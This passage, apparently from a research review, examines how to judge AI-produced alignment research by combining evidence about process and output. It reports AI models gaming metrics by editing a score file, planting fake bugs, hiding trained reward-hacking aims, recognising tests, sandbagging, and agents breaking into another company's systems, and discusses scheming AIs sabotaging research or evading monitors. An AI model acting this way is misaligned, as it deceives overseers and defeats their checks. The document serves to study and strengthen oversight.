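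Current methods are far from this. One of the more promising results is in Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduces the *Jacobian lens*, a way of listing words that a model is disposed to say but may never write.

A model represents its work at each layer as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measure how small changes in *h* affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later, and average the effects over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix, *J*. They then calculate

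softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into scores for words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the ones that *h* makes the model more likely to say at some point.

The researchers applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In another, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model made this decision, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception.

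The transcripts already showed that the model had cheated, so the lens mainly added information about what was going on inside it. A harder test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its training rewards and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. This suggests that the lens can help reveal an aim that a model's answers don't show, at least when researchers have planted the aim and know which words to look for.

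The lens also exposed a problem with judging a model by its behaviour in tests. In a scenario that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early on. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 when the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for such words. It still refused on ethical grounds in most of the runs with suppression, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test. However, an evaluator who had seen only the first 180 runs would have been too confident in that behaviour.

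Reading the lens takes a lot of interpretation. The word "fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 was looking at search results that someone else had fabricated. There it apparently reflected the model's suspicion of the results, while with the planted bug it reflected the model's own deception. The lens lists words without showing how they relate, so people have to work out from the context who is deceiving whom. It also covers only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

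More fundamentally, the model can do well-practised tasks without using the part of its activity that the lens reads. A habit of misleading people might become automatic in the same way. Partly for this reason, the researchers don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring alignment. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. His replication makes the basic results less likely to be peculiar to Claude, but it doesn't remove these limits.

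### Training on a signal or checking with it

Developers can train the model to produce better evidence about the process, or they can keep that evidence out of training and use it only to check the model. The choice affects how useful the evidence is afterwards.

Suppose an agent cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and admits it in its chain of thought on 15 of them. Developers who use a monitor only to detect cheating learn of those 15 cases and can look for the cause. If they instead penalise the agent for each admission, the number of flagged cases may fall to zero. The agent may have stopped cheating, or it may still cheat on all 20 tasks without mentioning it. Either change would avoid the penalty, and the developers can no longer use the monitor to tell which one happened.

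Korbak and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, warn that training directly on a chain of thought may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. When developers reward only the final result, they put no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the developers would penalise in an answer, which makes it useful to a monitor.

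Training can still put some pressure on a model to satisfy the monitor, even when the monitor's verdicts are kept out of the reward. Training a model to give attractive answers may also change its reasoning, because the same network produces both. Developers may use a monitor to find flaws in their training environments, fix them and train again. Over several rounds, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't catch. An evaluator should ask how often the developers have changed the model in response to the monitor, because the more often they have, the less the monitor serves as only a check.

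Some of this loss may be worth accepting. Korbak and colleagues think that training on the reasoning might lead models to reason more safely, and might help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. If the training greatly improved a model's alignment and made monitoring only slightly worse, developers could reasonably go ahead. But the improvement would be difficult to confirm, because developers would need evidence unaffected by the training.

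An experiment in the Jacobian lens paper gives an example of such evidence. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on how to behave in the task itself. On a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became more common in the lens. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for such words, the score rose to 0.22.

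The result is persuasive because the researchers measured behaviour separately from the readout and showed that the internal change caused most of the improvement. The changed readout alone wouldn't have been convincing, because the training could have taught the model to represent honesty without acting on it. The same reasoning applies to work records. If developers trained research agents to pass an automated audit of their logs, they would need another way to find out whether the research had improved or only the logs.

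### Who gets to see the evidence

Anyone with a copy can examine a finished paper, but the logs, chains of thought and internal activity behind an AI company's research mostly stay inside the company. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. That would help with published work, but a company's decision about its next model may depend on research that it never submits for publication.

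Outsiders therefore depend largely on what developers choose to disclose. The public knows that Astra is harder to monitor because OpenAI measured the change and reported it. Korbak and colleagues recommend that all leading developers publish such measurements. This would make disclosure more regular, but developers would still be reporting on themselves.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an external interface, which shows how a model responds but very little about how a company uses and monitors it. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

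There have been two early trials. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Access to a work record is therefore not enough, because somebody still has to read it, and a large automated research project could produce far more than a few people can read.

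The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any further request. It could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings it merely disliked. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

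Companies have reason to hesitate because evaluators might come across trade secrets or evidence of wrongdoing, and staff would have to spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues think that vetting, supervision and terms agreed in advance can keep these problems manageable, as they do in other industries.

Their proposal mainly addresses the risks of companies' internal use of AI, such as agents escaping their restrictions, rather than whether a particular research result is true. But automated alignment research is itself an internal use of AI, and judging it would require much of the same access. Evaluators who could read agents' logs and question staff could ask how many experiments a team had run before the one in its safety case, or whether it had trained the model against the monitor that now detected no problems.

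## How the two kinds of evidence combine

The two kinds of evaluation can depend on each other. Carlsmith gives the example of a police investigator who asks a suspect where he was on the night of a murder. The suspect gives a detailed, consistent account, and the investigator decides that he is probably telling the truth. The investigator has examined the story, which is the output, but its detail and consistency count in the suspect's favour only because of a belief about the suspect, that he couldn't easily have made it up. A superintelligence could invent an equally good alibi for any night of the year, so the same story from it would be almost worthless as evidence.

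The employer whose review catches innocent bugs but not deliberately hidden ones is in a similar position. A clean review is weaker evidence that the code has no bugs when the employer has no separate reason to trust the employee, even if the code and the review are the same.

Goldman's point about experts who copy one another also applies to consistent stories. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* models how much a set of reports from partly reliable sources should raise someone's confidence, and assumes that no source's report is affected by what the others report. Two strangers who separately guessed at random which of a town's 50 bars a suspect was in would have only a one in 50 chance of agreeing, but the suspect can name the same bar twice just by remembering his first answer. The abstract, graphs and discussion of an AI-written paper usually have a single author too,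 so their agreement is weak evidence that the paper is right.

### The odds rule

Probability theory has a rule for combining the two kinds of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If work has a 75% chance of being sound, the odds that it is sound are 75 to 25, or 3. An evaluator who starts with some odds and then sees the work pass a check should change them as follows:

posterior odds that the work is sound = prior odds × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound).

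The prior odds come from what the evaluator knows about the process before examining the work. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more likely sound work is to pass than unsound work.

*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), an introduction to probability in criminal trials, explains the rule with two kinds of box. One kind contains only white balls, and the other contains one white ball and twelve black ones. Someone draws a white ball from a box of unknown kind. An all-white box is 13 times as likely as a mixed box to produce a white ball, so the Bayes factor is 13. If the two kinds are equally common, the probability that the box is all-white is 13/14, or about 93%. If mixed boxes are 13 times as common, the probability is only 50%.

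Process evidence affects the prior odds, and it also affects the Bayes factor for the output evidence, because P(pass | unsound) depends on who produced the unsound work. Suppose that a true alibi is detailed and consistent 80% of the time, and that an ordinary liar's alibi is 5% of the time. The Bayes factor is then 16. A superintelligent liar would give a detailed, consistent alibi at least as often as an honest person, which brings the factor down to 1 or less. The alibi's detail and consistency then give the investigator no reason to believe it more, even if the superintelligence was no more likely than anyone else to be guilty.

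Training can push the prior odds and the Bayes factor in opposite directions. In the earlier illustration of what Bowkis and colleagues call optimisation pressure, training on reviewers' approval halved an AI's errors but cut the share that reviewers caught from 50% to 18%. Suppose that this reduces the share of unsound projects from 20% to 10%, and that sound work passes review 90% of the time. The prior odds that a project is sound rise from 4 to 9, but the Bayes factor for a pass falls from 1.8 to about 1.1. The chance that a project that passes review is sound therefore rises from 88% to 91%. An evaluator who noticed that the AI had improved but assumed that review worked as well as before would put the chance at 94%.

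### A few researchers whose mistakes are hard to catch

The numbers in the next example are also invented. Ordinary researchers produce sound work 70% of the time. Review passes 90% of sound work and 10% of ordinary researchers' unsound work. Hard-to-catch researchers produce sound work only 30% of the time, and review passes 90% of their unsound work. They might be saboteurs, or AIs that have learned from training which mistakes reviewers miss. The evaluator can't tell the two kinds of researcher apart.

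If 10% of researchers are hard to catch, 1,000 projects turn out like this:

| | Sound projects | Sound and passed | Unsound projects | Unsound and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 by ordinary researchers | 630 | 567 | 270 | 27 |
| 100 by hard-to-catch researchers | 30 | 27 | 70 | 63 |
| All | 660 | 594 | 340 | 90 |

Of the 684 projects that pass, 594 are sound, so a project that passes has an 87% chance of being sound. If only 1% of researchers were hard to catch, that chance would be 95%.

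The evaluator gains more by identifying the hard-to-catch researchers, or by designing a review that works on them, than by reviewing more carefully. If more careful review let through 5% of ordinary researchers' unsound projects instead of 10%, the 87% would rise only to 89%. Even if it caught all of them, the figure would be only 90%, because the 63 unsound projects by hard-to-catch researchers would still pass. Halving the rate at which hard-to-catch researchers' unsound projects pass would raise the 87% to 91%.

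The lower Bayes factor accounts for most of the drop in the chance that work which passes review is sound. If the hard-to-catch researchers did equally poor work but review caught it at the ordinary rate, work that passed would still have about a 95% chance of being sound. An evaluator therefore needs to know how hard an AI's mistakes are for a reviewer to catch, as well as how often it makes them.

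D'Agostini derives a similar limit for evidence that reaches a court through a witness. Let λ be the probability that the witness reports a result when it didn't happen, divided by the probability that the witness reports it when it did. The report can't multiply the odds by more than 1/λ, however strong the result would have been as evidence if the court had seen it directly.

For example, suppose an agent reports that its detector caught all 200 deceptive models in a test and flagged none of the 200 honest ones. If true, this result might be overwhelming evidence that the detector works on models of this kind. But if the agent is a twentieth as likely to make this report when it is false as when it is true, the report can't multiply the odds that the detector works by more than 20. Testing 2,000 models wouldn't raise that limit if the evaluator still had only the agent's report. Rerunning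 the test independently would, because the evaluator would no longer be relying on that report.

D'Agostini also points out that a probability depends on which hypotheses a person has considered. Someone who never considers hard-to-catch researchers will calculate 95%, which would be correct if there were none, and will find no sign in the passing papers that this is too high.

### How the number of tries changes a result

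If a true claim passes a test 90% of the time and a false one passes 5% of the time, a pass has a Bayes factor of 18. It would raise a claim's probability from 50% to about 95%.

Now suppose that an agent runs the test 20 times, with small changes to the data or analysis, and reports only that the claim passed. If the tries are independent, a false claim passes at least once with a probability of

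1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64.

A true claim is almost certain to pass at least once, and a false claim has a 64% chance of doing so, so the Bayes factor is about 1/0.64, or 1.6. This raises the probability of a claim that started with even odds to about 61%. So the evaluator needs to get the number of tries from the work record.

The full record would be even more useful. A true claim should pass about 18 of the 20 tests, and a false claim should pass about 1. If the log contains one pass and 19 failures, the evaluator should treat it as strong evidence that the claim is false, not just as a reason to discount the agent's report. In practice, repeated tries often share data and code, so they aren't independent. The chance that a false claim passes at least once is then between 5% and 64%, and the evaluator may not know where in that range it falls.

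Repeated attempts can produce a passing result by chance, even when no one is dishonest. An agent told to keep working until a test passes will keep retrying, and developers can do the same with a safety test by adjusting a model and retesting it whenever it fails. The final pass reflects real progress if each adjustment fixed the cause of a failure, but only luck if the adjustments were more or less random. The test result looks the same either way, so an evaluator has to find out what the developers changed and why they expected it to help.

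### When the result changes the view of the researcher

The output can also be evidence about the process. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) points out that ordinary Bayesian reasoning assumes a message comes from its apparent source. In its example, someone who gets a text from a family member asking for money may worry about what has happened to that relative. If the same text comes from an acquaintance, the recipient may first suspect a scam, because an acquaintance is so unlikely to ask for money that a less innocent explanation becomes more plausible.

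A surprisingly good research result can have the same effect. Suppose an agent's methods usually improve a score by a few points, and then it reports a perfect score. If one project in 1,000 is a breakthrough of this size and one in 100 gets a perfect score by cheating on the test, the odds are 10 to 1 that the agent cheated. The agent that Anthropic disqualified for reading off the answers had found a way to cheat like this. A very good score is therefore a reason to check the log before accepting the result.

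A long run of successes can also be misleading. In the example with 1,000 projects, ordinary researchers pass review 66% of the time. Hard-to-catch researchers pass 90% of the time, because their unsound work passes as easily as their sound work. If a researcher passes ten reviews in a row, the probability that they are hard to catch rises from 10% to about 71%.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody in the example is excellent. A researcher whose work was sound 99% of the time would pass about 89% of reviews, almost the same record as a hard-to-catch researcher. So a researcher with this record is probably either excellent or very good at getting past reviewers, and more reviews of the same kind won't settle which. The evaluator needs results that don't depend on the reviewers, such as a prediction that an experiment later confirms.

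The reasoning can also become circular. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how people use their beliefs to judge whether a source is reliable, and then use the source's testimony to support those beliefs. If they consider only some of the available testimony, their evidence that the source is reliable can become the same as their evidence for its claims. A laboratory might accept ten reports mainly because it trusts the agent, and then cite the accepted reports as the agent's good record, even though accepting them gave it no new evidence.

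The circular reasoning is harder to notice when AIs also design the tests. Human researchers have mostly chosen which measures research agents try to improve, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own eventually. A flawed measure would affect all later research that tried to improve on it. Each piece of that research could pass, which would seem to confirm both the agent's ability and the measure's quality.

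### Which evidence has to carry the weight

If reviewers can't tell good work from bad, sound and unsound work pass equally often. The Bayes factor is then 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, and any confidence the evaluator has must come from the process. This is why Carlsmith thinks process-focused methods matter more as the evidence from the output gets weaker.

Process evidence is weaker if the model might be scheming, because a good record on checkable tasks does little to rule that out. Unless the evaluator has other evidence, for example from the model's internal workings, the prior odds that the work can be trusted stay low. Output-focused methods then have to "make up the difference", as Carlsmith puts it, but a check helps only if deliberately sabotaged work would fail it.

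These numbers are also invented. In each row, 90% of sound work passes. The second column is the share of unsound work that passes.

| | Prior odds | Unsound work that passes | Bayes factor | Chance that passing work is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work by a trusted AI | 9 | 2% | 45 | 99.8% |
| Conceptual work by a trusted AI | 9 | 60% | 1.5 | 93% |
| Checkable work by a possibly scheming AI | 1 | 5% | 18 | 95% |
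| Conceptual work by a possibly scheming AI | 1 | 90% | 1 | 50% |

The evaluator is about equally confident in conceptual work by a trusted AI and checkable work by a suspect one, but for different reasons. Confidence in the trusted AI's work was already 90% before anyone read it, and the review added three percentage points. For the suspect AI's work, confidence started at 50%, and checking the work raised it to about the same level.

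A laboratory can also apply the rule in reverse, starting from the confidence that a decision requires. Suppose it wants to be 99% sure of a result, which means odds of 99 to 1. If its review has a Bayes factor of 1.5, the process evidence alone must make the laboratory about 98.5% sure before anyone reads the work. If the prior odds are even, the review needs a Bayes factor of 99, so it can pass unsound work no more than about 0.9% of the time. When the AI may be a schemer, that limit must hold for work it has sabotaged.

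Some checks may be good enough, such as the benchmarks in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They are chosen in advance and determine whether a fix works, so the verdict doesn't depend on how persuasively an agent describes its method. But sabotage is harder for a check to catch than ordinary cheating. An AI that wants a high score needs its deception to last only until it gets the score, while a saboteur may want the flaw to stay hidden long after the project ends. Repeating an experiment a month later would probably expose a faked score but might not expose a flaw that appears only in a more capable model.

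### Conceptual work by an AI that may be scheming

In the last row of the table, the evaluator learns nothing from a pass. The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect real cases to be bad. An evaluator normally makes up for weak output evidence with process evidence, or the reverse. With conceptual work by a possible schemer, both kinds of evidence are weak, so neither can make up for the other. The AI may also know which arguments its reviewers find convincing, and have a reason to use that knowledge against them.

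Conceptual disputes about alignment are hard to settle even when both sides are honest. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, on his long disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky says that both of them are honest and that people still can't work out who is right. He doubts that those people could verify arguments from something that thinks quite differently from a human and might be lying.

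Carlsmith thinks that experiments and formal methods leave a saboteur far fewer options than purely verbal argument does. He asks whether Einstein could have led physics down the wrong path if other physicists had been on the lookout for it, and whether a team of biologists somewhat better than today's best could falsely convince their field that they had cured cancer. In the cancer example, the patients would still be ill, whereas a false argument about what a future AI system would do might not be contradicted by any such evidence until somebody built the system. Carlsmith expects people to disagree about the Einstein and cancer cases, and notes that science's good record comes from fields that haven't had to withstand much deliberate sabotage.

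Carlsmith's response is to start with the work that people can check. If AIs can do a lot of sound empirical alignment research, people can use it to develop better ways to detect scheming and test how AIs generalize. This would improve the process evidence before anyone has to rely on an AI's conceptual work. In the table, better evidence that the AI can be trusted would move the figure for its conceptual work from 50% towards 93%.

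He allows that people might even use scheming AIs for this empirical research, but he calls the idea scary and thinks the first response should be to look for another plan. People would have to catch sabotage, get the AIs to do their best work, and prevent other dangers, such as the AIs copying themselves out of the laboratory or manipulating its staff. They should also treat the arrangement as temporary and aim to learn enough to rule out scheming in later systems. Since possible schemers would be helping to build a test for schemers, the results can't raise people's trust by much unless people can check that research very thoroughly.

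### Good work that an AI holds back

Even if everything a scheming AI delivers is true, it could still be doing less than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Carlsmith gives the example of Einstein, who could have withheld his best efforts. Other physicists could have checked every paper he published without learning that he was keeping relativity to himself.

Better checking doesn't reveal withheld work, because reviewers can check only what the AI hands over. Suppose an AI could produce ten useful results but chooses to produce three minor ones. A perfect reviewer would approve all three, but she would need to know what the AI was capable of to find out that seven were missing. *Propensities Please* (2026) makes the general point that people have to measure sandbagging against the model's true capability, which they may not know.

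Besides losing time, the developers could draw the wrong conclusion. If an AI does excellent work on most subjects but poor work on detecting schemers, they might conclude that schemers are hard to detect. That inference is sound only if the AI was really trying. Suppose a capable AI that tries would find a working detector 80% of the time when one exists. Its failure is then good evidence that none exists. An AI that was holding back might submit an identical report, but its failure would be no evidence at all.

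Checking still matters because developers can't train an AI to do better work unless they can recognise better work. Carlsmith discusses the hypothesis that an AI won't succeed in holding back on tasks where people can check how well it did. He calls this "no sandbagging on checkable tasks". If it is true, making alignment research easier to check would also help with sandbagging, but he treats drawing out an AI's full ability as an additional challenge. Developers may be able to estimate a minimum for that ability from other evidence, such as what the model has done on similar problems or what less capable models can do. But if the AI is the first to be able to do something, they have no earlier result that would show it is holding back.

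### Does trust require understanding or a system already known to be safe?

*Automation collapse*, a post by Geoffrey Irving and co-authors, argues that experiments on AI-designed safety methods can't spare people the work of understanding why those methods are safe. It compares three ways of using AI to develop a training method that produces safe and highly capable systems:

- People design the overall method and leave AIs to fill in the details.
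- An AI designs the method, and people judge it by experiments on the systems it produces.
- An AI designs the method, and people check its reasoning as well as the experiments.

Irving and his co-authors argue that judging an AI's design by experiment alone "collapses" into one of the alternative approaches. Its appeal is that people wouldn't have to follow the AI's reasoning, but they find only two ways to be as confident in it as in the alternatives. People might come to understand what the AI did and why the systems it trained should be safe, which would mean checking its reasoning after all. Or they might have good reason to think that the whole arrangement, including the research agent, its tools and the tests, can be relied on to do complex tasks safely. In that case, people would already have designed a safe and highly capable system and left only the details to AI.

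The post concludes that automation is still worth pursuing because it might make progress much faster, but that the arrangement needs the same scrutiny as any safety method designed by people. Before starting, its designers should write a safety case that explains why the tests would catch an unsafe result. They might trust an imperfect test because they think the agent won't try very hard to exploit its weaknesses. They could be right, but they would still need to explain why the limit on the agent's effort is enough.

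An example in the post shows how hard it is to judge an experiment without knowing how it was made. A *honeypot* is a test situation designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Suppose a research agent makes one by rewording a harmless request thousands of times until one version gets a mostly well-behaved model to do something bad. The transcript might look like a natural failure, although real users would almost never type those words. People who saw only the transcript could reject a good training method. To interpret it correctly, they would need to know how the agent found the request, including how many versions it tried.

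The dilemma looks too strict if "understand" and "known to be safe" are all or nothing. People can understand part of a result and have moderate trust in the AI that produced it, and the odds rule combines the two. Suppose the process evidence makes a result 80% likely to be sound, or odds of 4, and a partial check has a Bayes factor of 5. The posterior odds are then 20, or about 95%. Starting from even odds, the check alone would have raised the probability only to about 83%.

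But this calculation assumes that the check catches as much of the AI's unsound work as the evaluator thinks. A Bayes factor of 5 means that 18% of unsound work passes when 90% of sound work does. Yet the process evidence might tend to miss AIs that have learned to please their evaluators, and the check might tend to miss the mistakes of those same AIs. If 81% of the unsound work that the process evidence missed passes the check, the Bayes factor is about 1.1 and the probability that the work is sound is 82%, barely higher than with the process evidence alone.

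Partial evidence therefore offers an alternative to the two options if the process evidence and the check fail for different reasons. For instance, a detector that reads a model's internal activity might catch an AI whose written work fools reviewers, provided that nobody trained the AI against the detector. Somebody has to argue that the process evidence and the check do fail for different reasons, and people have to be able to judge that argument. This requires much of what Irving and his co-authors ask for in a safety case. They are right that experiments can't replace the argument, but people may be able to make it without understanding everything the AI did or knowing in advance that the AI was safe.

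Readers of the post raised a similar issue. One noted that people can learn about any process by studying its design or by running it and observing its output, and that observations also need an argument for why they establish safety. Another asked how people could be confident that AI-supplied details don't compromise a human-designed method, and why checking an AI's reasoning wouldn't fail in the same way. If these objections are right, every version of automated alignment research, including those the post uses as its standard, relies on some mixture of incomplete understanding and incomplete trust.

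If the two kinds of evidence together give 95% confidence in a result, that may be enough to choose the next experiment. But a one in 20 chance of error is far too high for releasing a system that could do irreversible harm. More checks would help if they were independent, but checks on many papers from the same AI may not be.

Irving and his co-authors suggest that an argument for why one arrangement works can help designers find a simpler one. If designers can explain why an open-ended research agent would find a model's dangerous behaviour, the same explanation may apply to a narrower system in which one AI only rewrites situations to provoke another. The narrower system is easier for people to analyse, and it may work with a less capable AI, which would probably be less able to produce unsound work that passes review. In the discussion, one of the co-authors accepts that a simpler version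 won't always exist, but thinks it is worth searching for one.

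## How science, management and safety engineering mix the two

Conference organisers, employers and the authorities that certify aircraft have to rely on work they can't check completely. They examine part of the output and part of what produced it, as an evaluator of automated research would. There is some evidence about how well their methods work.

### Two committees read the same papers

Review at NeurIPS is mostly output-focused by design, and the conference hides authors' names from reviewers. In 2021 the organisers began asking authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, which adds a little evidence about the process.

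Leike's figure of 77% agreement between committees comes from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They copied a random 10% of the submissions and sent the two copies to separate committees, without telling either committee. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, 203 (23.0%) were accepted by only one committee.

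Many of these papers were borderline. The organisers later showed the other committee's reviews to the chairs responsible for split papers. In their replies, 48% said that the paper could have gone either way, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee was right. Other splits are more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on review for safety. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had accepted them.

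The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 of the copied papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A laboratory that asked reviewers to pick the few best results from thousands of AI-written papers could expect similar disagreement.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, return to the first experiment of this kind, which they ran in 2014. The committees split on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence treated each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts:

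score = quality of the paper + general leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper.

They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they corrected for leniency, the part that reviewers share explained about half of the variation in scores, or 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27). On these figures, averaging the scores of three reviewers would raise the shared part to about 75%, and averaging ten would raise it to about 91%. But "quality" in this model means whatever reviewers agree on, so it includes any mistake they all make. Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as correctness, since two committees that both chose the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

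They also looked up the papers' citation counts seven years later. Review scores did not correlate significantly with citations among accepted papers, and correlated only weakly (0.22) among rejected ones. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. However, citations measure influence, and a paper can be influential even if its results are false.

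The inconsistency probably extends beyond NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates review at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation for 2021 closely matches the disagreement NeurIPS measured that year.

### Accepting a study before it has a result

Some journals, especially in psychology, now offer a format called a *registered report*. Researchers submit their question and methods before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the design, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers later compare the finished paper with the plan.

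Reviewers make the main decision before there are any results, so they judge the process that will produce them. The format also reduces the temptation to run 20 analyses and report the one that worked, because the plan fixes the analysis in advance. AI agents can work under the same kind of restriction.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

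A little arithmetic shows why 96% is suspicious. Let *h* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let the *power* of a study be its chance of detecting a true effect. If 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive by luck, the share of positive results should be

*h* × power + (1 − *h*) × 0.05.

The rate of positive results in a field can't exceed the statistical power of its studies, even if every hypothesis is true. With a power of 50%, for example, at most 50% of results can be positive. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies have notoriously low power. The field's high rate of positive results is therefore possible only if researchers and journals leave out many negative results.

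The 52-point gap may still exaggerate how much the format improves honesty, because researchers chose their own format. They may prefer a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat a disputed experiment. Registered reports would then test more false hypotheses and produce fewer positive results, even if everyone reported honestly. In the formula, a power of 90% and a positive rate of 44% imply that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. The choice of hypotheses could therefore explain much of the low rate for registered reports, but it can't explain the high rate for ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues cautiously call the reduction of publication bias and false positives a "plausible factor".

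O'Mahony (2023) noted in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that there was still relatively little evidence about whether registered reports work as intended. Her project aimed to match them closely with ordinary papers, which should make the comparison fairer.

However well the format works, it depends on reviewers who can recognise a good design. That may be a problem in AI safety. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers in the field initially agreed on which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than chance. A fixed plan also can't help if the experiment measures the wrong thing.

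### Managing work that is hard to measure

Employers have to decide whether to supervise how people work or to judge what they produce. In 1979 the management scholar William Ouchi argued that the choice depends on how well employers can measure the output and how well they understand the work.

| | Output is easy to measure | Output is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Employer understands the work well | Control either behaviour or output | Control behaviour |
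| Employer understands the work poorly | Control output | Rely on selection, training and shared values |

The manager of a tin-can factory knows what each worker should be doing and can watch them do it. The owner of a clothes boutique may not know exactly what makes a good salesperson but can count the sales. Ouchi's example of a workplace where neither method works well is a research laboratory. The director can't tell by watching a scientist think whether the thinking will lead anywhere, and may have to wait years to learn whether a result matters.

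In that case, the organisation can still use what Ouchi called *clan* control. It chooses its people carefully and relies on long training and shared values to make them want to do good work. Kathleen Eisenhardt developed the theory in 1985 by adding economic ideas about risk. An employer can spend money to observe behaviour better or can pay for results, but paying for results makes workers bear the risk of bad luck. When neither is practical, Eisenhardt also turns to choosing people carefully and shaping their values.

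Conceptual alignment research by an AI belongs in the bottom right of the table. The equivalent of clan control would be to train the AI to care about finding the truth and then rely on that motive. Hospitals and universities do something similar with doctors and professors, but they start with people whose motives are broadly familiar. An AI's developers have to instil the motives and then find out whether they succeeded.

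Experiments on *accountability* have tested whether people judge better when they have to answer for their results or for how they reached them. Earlier research suggested that a focus on outcomes tends to make judgement worse. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this over a longer period in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups for a ten-month tournament. One group had to answer for the accuracy of its forecasts, another for its way of reaching them, a third for both, and a control group for neither.

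Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their process. Those held accountable for both scored in between, and the gap between them and the accuracy group was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that evaluators should use outcomes where they can get them, and that asking for good process as well needn't do much harm. But forecasting tournament questions are resolved within months, so the experiment can't show what works when no outcome will arrive in time, which is what makes conceptual research hard to judge.

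The benefits of accountability also depend on the task. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites conditions under which accountability makes people's confidence better match their accuracy. But *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of randomness, and sometimes made it worse.

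Managers' own preferences may not be a good guide. In two studies by Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013), conservative managers preferred to hold people accountable for outcomes, while liberal managers preferred to hold them accountable for process. The split widened when the subject was public schools and reversed when it was affirmative action. How much people already trust AI companies may likewise influence how they think AI research should be evaluated.

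### Why tests can't show that software almost never fails

Safety engineers have the most exact account of what output-focused evidence can establish. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

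Suppose that software fails at some constant but unknown rate, and that an evaluator starts with no view about what the rate is. On one way of representing this ignorance, if the software has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must first run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

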